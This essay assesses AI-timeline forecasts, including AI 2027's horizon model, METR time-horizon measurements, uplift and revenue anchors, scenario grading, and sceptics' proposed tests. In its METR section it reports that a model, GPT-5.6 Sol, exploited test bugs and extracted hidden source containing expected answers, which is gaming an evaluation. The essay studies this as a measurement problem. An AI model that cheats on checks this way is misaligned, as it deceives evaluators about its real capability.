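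In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, much of it about this curve. The 10% was one of the most influential numbers in the model, yet it had no range of uncertainty and little justification. Another critic had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date was still in 2026. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other only a few months of work.

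*AI 2027* gave several reasons to expect acceleration. The trend had recently sped up. For people, moving from one-month to two-month tasks seems to require less new skill than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. And AI that is better than humans at everything might have no limit on task length. *AI 2027* also argued from companies releasing their models sooner after training them, but by titotal's analysis this is evidence against acceleration.

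Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they would drop that last argument. They admitted that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model's typical output, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but still thought some acceleration was plausible, especially at long horizons, because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks seems easier to them than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They defended using judgement where there was no data, and called their model the least bad one available.

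By the time of their reply, Lifland had revised the model, and its two methods gave a 25–40% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027. They said the probability would be significantly lower, though still above 10%, for someone very confident that horizons have no built-in acceleration. So titotal was right that the early date depended heavily on the curve, but rejecting the curve doesn't make the probability of that date negligible.

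Some of the model's defenders argued that its authors already had reasons to expect fast progress and used the model only to check that those reasons didn't conflict with known trends. If so, refuting the curve would leave most of their view intact, much as Hofstadter kept his after Deep Blue. The model seems to have partly shaped their views. Kokotajlo moved his median later, to 2028, in significant part because of the modelling. But Lifland put the superhuman coder at 2030 when the model gave December 2028, because he expected the model to contain mistakes. Forecasters can show how far they rely on a model by giving both its date and their own and explaining the difference.

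### What METR's measurements can settle

For each AI model, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve relating the model's chance of success on a task to how long the task takes a human expert, then finds the task lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%. The figures here come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

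| AI model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
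| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Since 2023 the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days (104–158), a little faster than the 4.5 months that *AI 2027*'s model started with. This rate doesn't show whether the doublings are getting shorter. Starting from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon reaches 1.6 hours after a year under the plain exponential and 1.9 hours under the superexponential. The interval for the early Mythos Preview's 80% horizon includes both values.

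After two years, in the spring of 2027, the exponential gives 10 hours and the superexponential gives 38. That difference would be large enough to tell the curves apart, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the set of tasks behind these figures, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. When METR (2026) expanded the set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

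Cheating adds to the problem. In June METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the tests and in one case extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the evaluators discard those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If horizons double every 129 days, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals more than a year and a half of progress.

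Measuring AI progress by how long tasks take people may also have exaggerated the acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes people. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. According to Metavert, the best models' horizons rose from about 4 minutes in early 2024 to between 15 and 30 minutes late that year. Some of the recent speed-up that *AI 2027* cited may have come from models moving through this easier range.

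Other uncertainties change a forecast less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate it would move a forecast by only five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

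In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of the new tasks, in which AI models designed evaluations for METR to use. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a related objection using OpenAI's internal data. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. Even a perfect measurement of the time horizon would not show how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

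### Replacing the anchor

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues ran into this problem with their next model, the AI Futures Model of December 2025. It forecasts the growth of effective compute, including AI's contribution to AI research, and requires an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder would need. At first they based that estimate on METR's horizons. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast by a similar amount.

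By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had decided that the horizon method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed so much about superexponential growth that the same data could lead to vastly different dates. The group added two other ways to set the level, one based on coding uplift and one based on the revenue of the leading AI company. It kept the horizon method but gave most weight to uplift.

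The uplift method has a simple version with three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part of the speed-up that AI adds, grows exponentially. If *u* is uplift today, *U* is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and *d* is the doubling time, then

months to an automated coder = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's middle estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026.

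| Inputs | Months | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| Target of 40× instead of 20× | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.2× today | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |
| Uplift of 1.2× today and doubling time of 10 months | 66 | February 2032 |

The target matters least, which is the method's main advantage, because Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds in the earlier model differed by a factor of 80, or more than two years at METR's current doubling time. The starting value matters more than you might expect, because the method subtracts one from the uplift. An uplift of 1.2 is only 40% below an uplift of 2, but subtracting one leaves 0.2 and 1, a fivefold difference. This is a serious weakness because estimates of present uplift range from 1.04 to 4.

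The doubling time matters most, because an error in it changes the whole wait by the same proportion, and it is also the easiest of the three inputs to check. Kokotajlo based his estimate partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees reported their own uplift. If employees always overstate the gain (uplift minus one) by the same factor, this makes the starting value wrong without affecting the doubling time. In an identical survey of the same people ten months later, the reported gain would be four times as large if the doubling time is 5 months, but only twice as large if it is 10.

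The revenue method doesn't have this advantage. It uses the observation that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess what the company's revenue will be when it first has an automated coder. Anyone can look up revenue, but revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of the company's computing power is used to serve customers. Estimating the revenue that would go with an automated coder takes as much judgement as estimating the time horizon did.

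### Do three anchors count as three pieces of evidence?

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date. He was struck by this, and pointed out that he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. A fourth estimate, based on how closely events had followed the *AI 2027* scenario, was similar. He became slightly more confident and moved his forecast earlier by one month.

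The agreement justifies a small revision like this, but not much more, because the three methods are not fully independent. The horizon and revenue methods both need a guess about conditions when an automated coder arrives. Someone who expects it in 2028, and knows roughly how fast revenue is growing, will tend to find the revenue figure for 2028 plausible without doing any arithmetic. The group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased in this way, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift inputs. All three methods also use the same forecast of effective compute, so if data centres open late, all three dates will be too early.

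The forecasters' disagreement is another reason for caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo had the same three methods and the same data, but one reader noticed that their dates had not moved closer together, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. With the inputs of Brendan Halstead, a third member of the group, the model produced a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60% to account for what the model left out.

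A stronger test of agreement would be to have a different forecaster choose each method's inputs, without seeing the other methods or any resulting dates. It would also help to fit each method to data up to the end of 2024 and check how well it predicts 2026. That would test the trends, but not the guesses about what an automated coder requires.

Changing the anchor was mostly an improvement, because it replaced an endpoint that nobody could specify with one that people can at least argue about. The drawback, which the group acknowledges, is that uplift is harder to measure than time horizon. The change doesn't seem to have been an attempt to protect the forecast from failure. METR's time horizons had been growing about as fast as the group expected, or faster, so the evidence had not gone against the forecast. The new methods also made the forecasts slightly earlier, whereas an attempt to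 protect them would more likely have made them later.

The change also passes Popper's test because it leads to new predictions that could fail. On Kokotajlo's inputs, coding uplift should reach 3× in January 2027, 5× in June and 9× in November. With a 10-month doubling time, it would be only 3× in June. A 2028 date therefore depends on the forecast for June 2027, provided that someone settles how to measure uplift before then.

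In August the group also clarified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The forecast would no longer apply if a government slowed development, so the group needs to say beforehand what counts as a slowdown. It could also run each old version of the model on the new data whenever it publishes an update, so that readers can see how much of a change in the date came from events and how much from changes to the model.

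## Grading dated scenarios against events

*AI 2027* also contains dozens of dated predictions that anyone can check without running a model. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project explains how to forecast with its own scenario. The method is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, and check whether events roughly follow it. If they do, you estimate their speed relative to the trajectory, then stretch or compress the remaining schedule to match.

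The estimate for each measure is a "pace of progress" multiplier. If a measure takes ten months after publication to reach the level that the scenario gave for the sixth month, its pace is 60%. The method works only if the scenario is right about what happens and in what order, because there is no pace to calculate if events go in a different direction altogether.

### The first grading

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 65%.

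| Measure | Prediction | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| 80% time horizon | Two versions of the curve | Level with one, behind the other | 104% or 66% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 | 44% |
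| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly as predicted, but probably no training run larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |
| AI's speed-up of research on AI software ("research uplift") | Growth from the level assumed for April 2025 | Still near that level at the end of 2025 | 17% |

The time horizon has two grades because there were two published forecasts. Progress matched a typical path from the forecasters' model, but was only 66% as fast as the curve on the misleading graph they had shared. The next grading will be harder to pass because the 80% horizon on the typical path reaches three working weeks by the end of 2026. If the actual 80% horizon doubles as often as the 50% horizon, it will grow from the early Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in April to only about 13 hours by then.

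The group thought most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. As predicted, companies advertised agents as personal assistants, and the agents struggled to find users. The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most. Some predictions were easy to get right, such as the account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification, which was already true when the scenario came out.

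### How a pace becomes a date

The simplest calculation assumes that the pace stays constant:

expected date = start + (date in the scenario − start) / pace.

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 (2025.25), and the group takes the start of 2027, 1.75 years later, as the scenario's date for an automated coder. If events move at 75% of the scenario's pace, the expected date is 2025.25 + 1.75/0.75 ≈ 2027.6, around the end of July 2027. At 65%, it is December 2027.

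In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group gave later dates, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because it expected growth in computing power and the number of human researchers to slow. It got these dates by setting its model to reproduce the 65%-pace dates without the slowdown, then adding the slowdown. The model leaves out AI's help with designing chips, which would make the dates earlier.

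The averaging method matters about as much. The group averaged within each category first, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them are about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A pace of 58% puts the automated coder in April 2028, and 84% puts it in May 2027, nearly a year earlier. The group had good reason to average by category, because it is much less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much there will be.

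Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues based the scenario in *AI 2027* (2025) on their single most likely year, which was earlier than their medians, so events can fall behind the scenario without falling behind their forecasts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that adding detail makes a scenario more useful but less likely to come true. His own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the scenario's date was March 2027. At a constant pace, his median corresponds to less than 45% of the scenario's pace, so by this measure events were moving faster than he had expected. Yet he moved his median later during 2025, so he can't have given the pace method much weight.

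### The August regrading

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%, depending on which measures you include and how you average them. Some of the rise reflected real developments, as revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and by spring valuations were close to the scenario's April figure of $1 trillion.

But the list of predictions had also changed. The group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. It skipped the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. It also split research uplift into two estimates, one for AI that the public can use and one for AI inside the companies. Dropping SWE-bench, one of the slowest measures, would raise the average even if nothing else had changed, while dropping the computing predictions would probably lower it. The group would have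 to grade the same list on both dates to show how much progress had sped up.

Its largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey it was using. That error shouldn't affect the dates, because AI won't arrive later if fewer people are worried about it. The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of that. It did better on the gap between Chinese and American models, which it put at about six months and the group estimated at seven.

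### Which prediction should count most

In his newsletter Second Thoughts in the spring of 2026, Steve Newman objected that the most important forecast, research uplift, was obscured in the 65% average. The acceleration in the second half of *AI 2027* depends on that uplift. Newman pointed out that reality was further behind the scenario on research uplift than on any other measure, at 17%, and that the average came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres.

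Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the 17% was misleading. After publishing the scenario, they had lowered their estimate of uplift in April 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their original estimate for the start, which made it look as if uplift had barely grown. Kokotajlo said uplift had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower level. Newman accepted this and corrected his post.

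After ten months at 17% of the scenario's pace, uplift has made less than two months of the scenario's progress and is about eight months behind. If that pace continues, the automated coder arrives in mid-2035. If uplift instead started lower and is growing as predicted, the delay stays at about eight months and the automated coder arrives in September 2027. The pace method assumes that every gap keeps widening, so it is badly wrong when the real error was in the starting point.

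The authors' reply is therefore right about the arithmetic, but it answers only part of Newman's objection. Lifland described the uplift figures as educated guesses, because nobody can observe uplift directly. The claim that uplift grew as fast as predicted compares two such guesses, both made by the people whose forecast is being graded. They had also misjudged the most important quantity in their scenario on the day they published it. Newman was right that readers should look at this measure separately, even though 17% was a poor summary of it.

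The authors' later revisions to their forecasts support him. In August, the overall pace led Kokotajlo to move his date by only one month. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, and attributed this mostly to AI's own help. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's whole human research staff, in 2027. Lifland's median had been around 2030, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, so one new estimate of uplift moved him by about three years.

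That estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and at the low end reality would probably be behind the scenario again. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the share that METR attributed to AI. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objected that the report "is missing too much". Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should shorten, but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

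### How many successes would the other side have predicted?

People outside the group have graded the scenario too. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, so the scenario was about one month early. That puts progress at more than 80% of the scenario's pace, well above the authors' own figure. But success with the early predictions is weak evidence for the later ones. The early ones mostly extended benchmark trends, while the later ones depend on a more controversial theory of self-improvement, as the Astral Codex Ten passage reposted in *ai 2027* noted.

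FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped make the original timelines forecast and was its most conservative contributor. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists what the company calls an unnerving number of parallels between the scenario and events. In the closest parallel, the scenario's AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic said much the same of Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws.

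Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs at the leading company. FutureSearch matches this with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but that decision applied to a whole company and was made for a different reason. A reader who looks for matches afterwards will find some in a story this detailed. FutureSearch admitted that it couldn't measure how many details were right, and moved its median for a superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031. It still expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government friction to slow progress later, so it had no reason to project the rest of the schedule at a constant pace.

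An independent tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario is more systematic. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Each of the 27 predictions that were confirmed, ahead or on track counts against the normal-technology view only if Narayanan and Kapoor would have thought it less likely than the scenario implied.

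Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor would have given 24 of the 27 predictions the same probabilities as Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the other three 40% each where Kokotajlo and Lifland gave 80%. If those three are independent, together they favour the faster view by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1. The other 24 don't favour either view. Nobody seems to have collected the other side's probabilities, so the real number of disagreements is unknown, but it is probably small. Narayanan and Kapoor would hardly have bet against the predictions that agents would bungle tasks in practice or that bureaucracy would slow the Defense Department's adoption of AI. Lifland replied to Newman that he still expected useful evidence before strong AGI, though it would need careful interpretation.

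According to the tracker, predictions about security and government were tending to come true early, while predictions about capabilities ran late. Mythos Preview found software flaws about a year before the AI in the scenario does anything similar. This could be one of the few successes that the other side would not have predicted. But finding flaws has a clear test of success, and both sides expect AI to master that kind of work first.

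### A survey that included both kinds of forecaster

The AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, avoided this problem by asking everyone the same questions. In early 2025 it collected forecasts from 421 people about where AI would be at the end of the year, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Half the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

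| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
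| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, apart from hacking. Their worst error was on revenue, which they underestimated by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have produced only $19 billion. They were also overconfident about revenue. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the true figure, compared with 70–87% on the benchmarks.

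People who expected such machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate than those of people with later dates, but the difference could easily be chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave almost no reason to trust one group's timelines over the other's. Epoch AI suggests this is because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines, if they think high scores mean less. It names this as a central difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil.

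Revenue might separate the two groups better, because it depends on whether people find AI useful outside tests. Epoch AI compared the groups only on benchmarks, so its published analysis doesn't show which one came closer on revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $60 billion a year counts against forecasts of slow adoption. But Newman argued that this was extraordinary for such a young technology and still low for AI as capable as its benchmark scores implied. Both sides could therefore cite the same figure as support unless they wrote down their forecasts first.

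Almost everyone else also expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with many people's forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were the main exception, and their forecasts were only a little too fast. What they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to 18 months.

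### Two scorecards for one essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an AI arms race between the United States and China. Two scorecards from nearly two years later differ on its clearest failure.

One scorecard singled out Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast. He had expected an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and in March 2026 the highest estimate was $60 billion. A reader objected that being wrong by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, wasn't bad for a two-year forecast. The other scorecard singled out the prediction that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. By mid-2026 the best of them were only about three to six months behind the leading companies' models.

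That verdict depends on how you read the essay. If Aschenbrenner meant only that the best models would stay private, he was right. The grader used a broader reading because the essay's policy advice depends on it. If rivals can download nearly equivalent models within months, guarding the best ones gains the United States time but doesn't deny anyone the technology. Checking what else in an argument would fail if a prediction failed is a good way to decide which predictions matter most. The grader also said in advance that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the verdict.

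But the scorecard does little to show which view of timelines is right. It rated three of eight predictions, about AI's performance in knowledge work, the growth of effective compute, and investment, as on track. It left AGI by 2027 open. Someone who expects slow change could have accepted all three successes, because none shows that AI can do a researcher's whole job. Both graders also relied heavily on Claude for the research, so their verdicts are more useful as a starting point than as independent checks.

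### Working backwards from Anthropic's forecast

Some forecasts give a final date but no earlier events to check. In a March 2025 post about its recommendations to the US government, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works independently for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. In the recommendations themselves, Anthropic said only that such systems "could emerge" that soon.

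In an article for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast a 6% chance of coming true. He would count it as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't automate AI research, most other research that people can do remotely, or most remote office work. Anthropic gave no probability, so he assumed about 50%. If the forecast failed, that would therefore favour his view over Anthropic's by only 94 to 50, less than 2 to 1, and it would come too late to be much use.

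Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt thought this prediction had probably failed but was also a poor test. AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, but employees reported that it made them only 20–40% faster.

Greenblatt derived milestones for Anthropic's forecast from *AI 2027*. He judged that AI in October 2025 had reached the level the scenario predicted for June 2025, and that the scenario reached powerful AI 27 months after that June, in September 2027. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by March 2027 left only 17 months from October 2025. He therefore compressed the rest of the schedule to about 60% of its length, which means progress had to run at about 160% of the scenario's pace from then on.

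| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8× | Engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3× | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5× | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | All research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | All AI research |

The March milestones were roughly met. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's 50% horizon to estimate performance on a company's real work. For the early Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had been using internally since February, that gives about nine hours, with a wide margin of error. In April, Anthropic's employees reported an average coding speed-up of 4×. That is probably too high, but Greenblatt's estimate for all AI research work, as cited in August, was 1.7×. He had expected about this level only in December, so progress was well ahead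 of his forecast.

The June milestones seem to have been missed. Two-week tasks would require a METR horizon of about 160 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested that month, reached that horizon only if cheating counts as success. Employees' reports would satisfy the 3× speed-up milestone, but Kokotajlo estimated 2× in August.

By September the gap was large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These aren't purely engineering tasks, and Anthropic's AI may do better, but they are far shorter than tasks lasting months, so full automation of research engineering this month is very unlikely. Naam thinks that data like this, from real work inside the companies, should replace forecasts based on benchmarks.

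METR's estimate of the overall speed-up suggests the opposite. Lifland and colleagues infer a speed-up of about 70% from METR's report, far above the 15–30% that Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Greenblatt had thought that even making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Either METR's estimate is too high, or AI helps research much more than its performance on long tasks suggests.

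In early December 2026, Anthropic's forecast is therefore still open. AI progress is far behind the forecast's schedule when measured by the length of tasks AI can do. It is nearly on schedule when measured by research uplift, because if reality is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, another five months at the scenario's pace leads to powerful AI in April 2027. But even Lifland and colleagues give only a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The chance by July 2027 must be lower, so Anthropic will probably miss its date, though by less than Greenblatt expected.

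## Forecasts staked by sceptics of short timelines

If Anthropic's forecast fails, that will support the sceptics only insofar as they predicted something different. Many of them don't think AGI is far away. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* (2025) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of today's AI, who could accept a forecast of eight to 15 years but thought four years "awfully unlikely". Marcus and the *AI 2027* team disagree mostly about whether current AI lacks something essential. If it does, the effects should be visible well before the 2030s.

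Marcus wrote that GPT-5's disappointing release in 2025 showed "decisively" that making models bigger no longer improved them enough to be worthwhile. Mowshowitz replied that the release had not tested scaling, because OpenAI had built GPT-5 to be cheap to run and it was smaller than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Marcus answered that OpenAI had implied the model would be a scaled-up one. They were arguing about the auxiliary assumption that GPT-5 was a scaled-up model, and could have avoided the dispute by agreeing beforehand how much computing power a fair test required.

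Other sceptics have said more clearly what would change their minds.

### The assistant that would change Narayanan's mind

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025), Arvind Narayanan explains why he expects slow progress outside the laboratory, and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, presses him for observations that would prove him wrong. He thinks an AI must learn to handle the odd cases in a job by doing that job inside real organisations, which takes time. Mistakes also matter more in some jobs than in others, since a research tool that writes a flawed report wastes an hour, while a shopping agent that makes a mistake spends someone's money.

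Cotra suggested several results, and Narayanan agreed that each would count against his view:

- By 2025 or 2026, a general personal assistant works out of the box, sending emails and booking flights well enough that people want to use it. This would "significantly change my evaluation", he said, because half a dozen separate obstacles would have fallen within a year or two.
- A small team builds an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. He didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.
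- Skills that AI learns in games or simulations carry over to open-ended real tasks.
- AI companies let their own systems act as team leaders, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.

In August 2026, Cotra scored some similar tasks on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She couldn't tell whether AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, but thought a wedding for 100 was clearly still beyond it. She reasoned that people would pay for that service, and that she would have heard about the first such wedding and might well have attended it.

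The first reasoning models had also disappointed people who expected skill at mathematics and coding to spread to errands. 80,000 Hours reported that this led a senior employee of an AI company to lengthen their timelines. The same article said that many people thought in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and the tools built around it were changing this. Cotra's scores suggest that any change had not gone far enough by August to satisfy Narayanan.

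With less than a month of 2026 left, the assistant test therefore looks unmet, though as worded it depends on the judgement of whoever uses the assistant. In Narayanan and Kapoor's work this year, the app-building agent invented a phone number and the research agents stalled on open-ended questions, which also fits his expectations.

Narayanan's likely response to an agent passing is less clear than it was in April 2025. That September, he and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their views. This is compatible with the first test, which is about a product that people choose to use, but harder to reconcile with the second, because an expensive prototype that nobody can buy is purely an advance in capability. They accepted that crossing such thresholds would put more strain on their claims about other barriers. Nothing on the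 April list had happened by then, so they weren't excusing a failed forecast. But if the wedding planner appears in 2027, readers should hold Narayanan to his earlier answer that it would be "super convincing".

### From tests to paid work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) checked more directly the claim that success in tests doesn't carry over to real work. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. By then the best models could fix about four-fifths of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, so the gap between tests and paid work was very large.

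In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort completed 41.3% of the paid projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each completed about 21%. Anyone who thought that better models would keep failing at such projects was wrong. The rise from one project in 40 to two in five took thirteen months, which also makes it hard to argue that getting models to do this work must take many years.

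Narayanan and Kapoor can still make the narrower claim that reliability remains a problem wherever mistakes are costly. The best agent falls short of the professional on almost three projects in five, and a client can't know which without checking. Freelance work also suits AI in one respect, because the client writes the brief for a stranger, who needs to know little about the client's business beyond what the brief and files contain. Most employees depend on knowledge they have built up over months.

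The index also can't show how the models learned to do the work. If they learned it from games, code and simulations, that is the transfer Narayanan said would count against him. If the companies trained them on thousands of similar projects, he was right that AI needs practice at the actual job, but wrong about how long that would take. In a 2025 discussion with Narayanan, Cotra pointed out that nobody can measure transfer without knowing what a model trained on, which the companies don't disclose.

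### How many people use AI at work

The slow-adoption forecast has been more accurate so far. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and use at work is rising gradually. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

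These figures differ partly because the Census counts businesses, so a café with three staff counts as much as a bank, while Gallup counts people. The daily figure is the most relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They complain in *AI as Normal Technology* that people confuse having access to AI with using it, and using it with relying on it. One survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only 12% used it to help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

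Four years after ChatGPT's release, most American workers still don't use AI every day. The slow-adoption view predicts this, but many people with short timelines predicted it too. Cotra worries that companies could use AI almost entirely for AI research and put just enough effort into products to keep investors interested. The effects on everyone else would then arrive late and all at once. She thinks the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and law firms, determine when AI replaces the last job but don't influence where the first drastic consequences appear.

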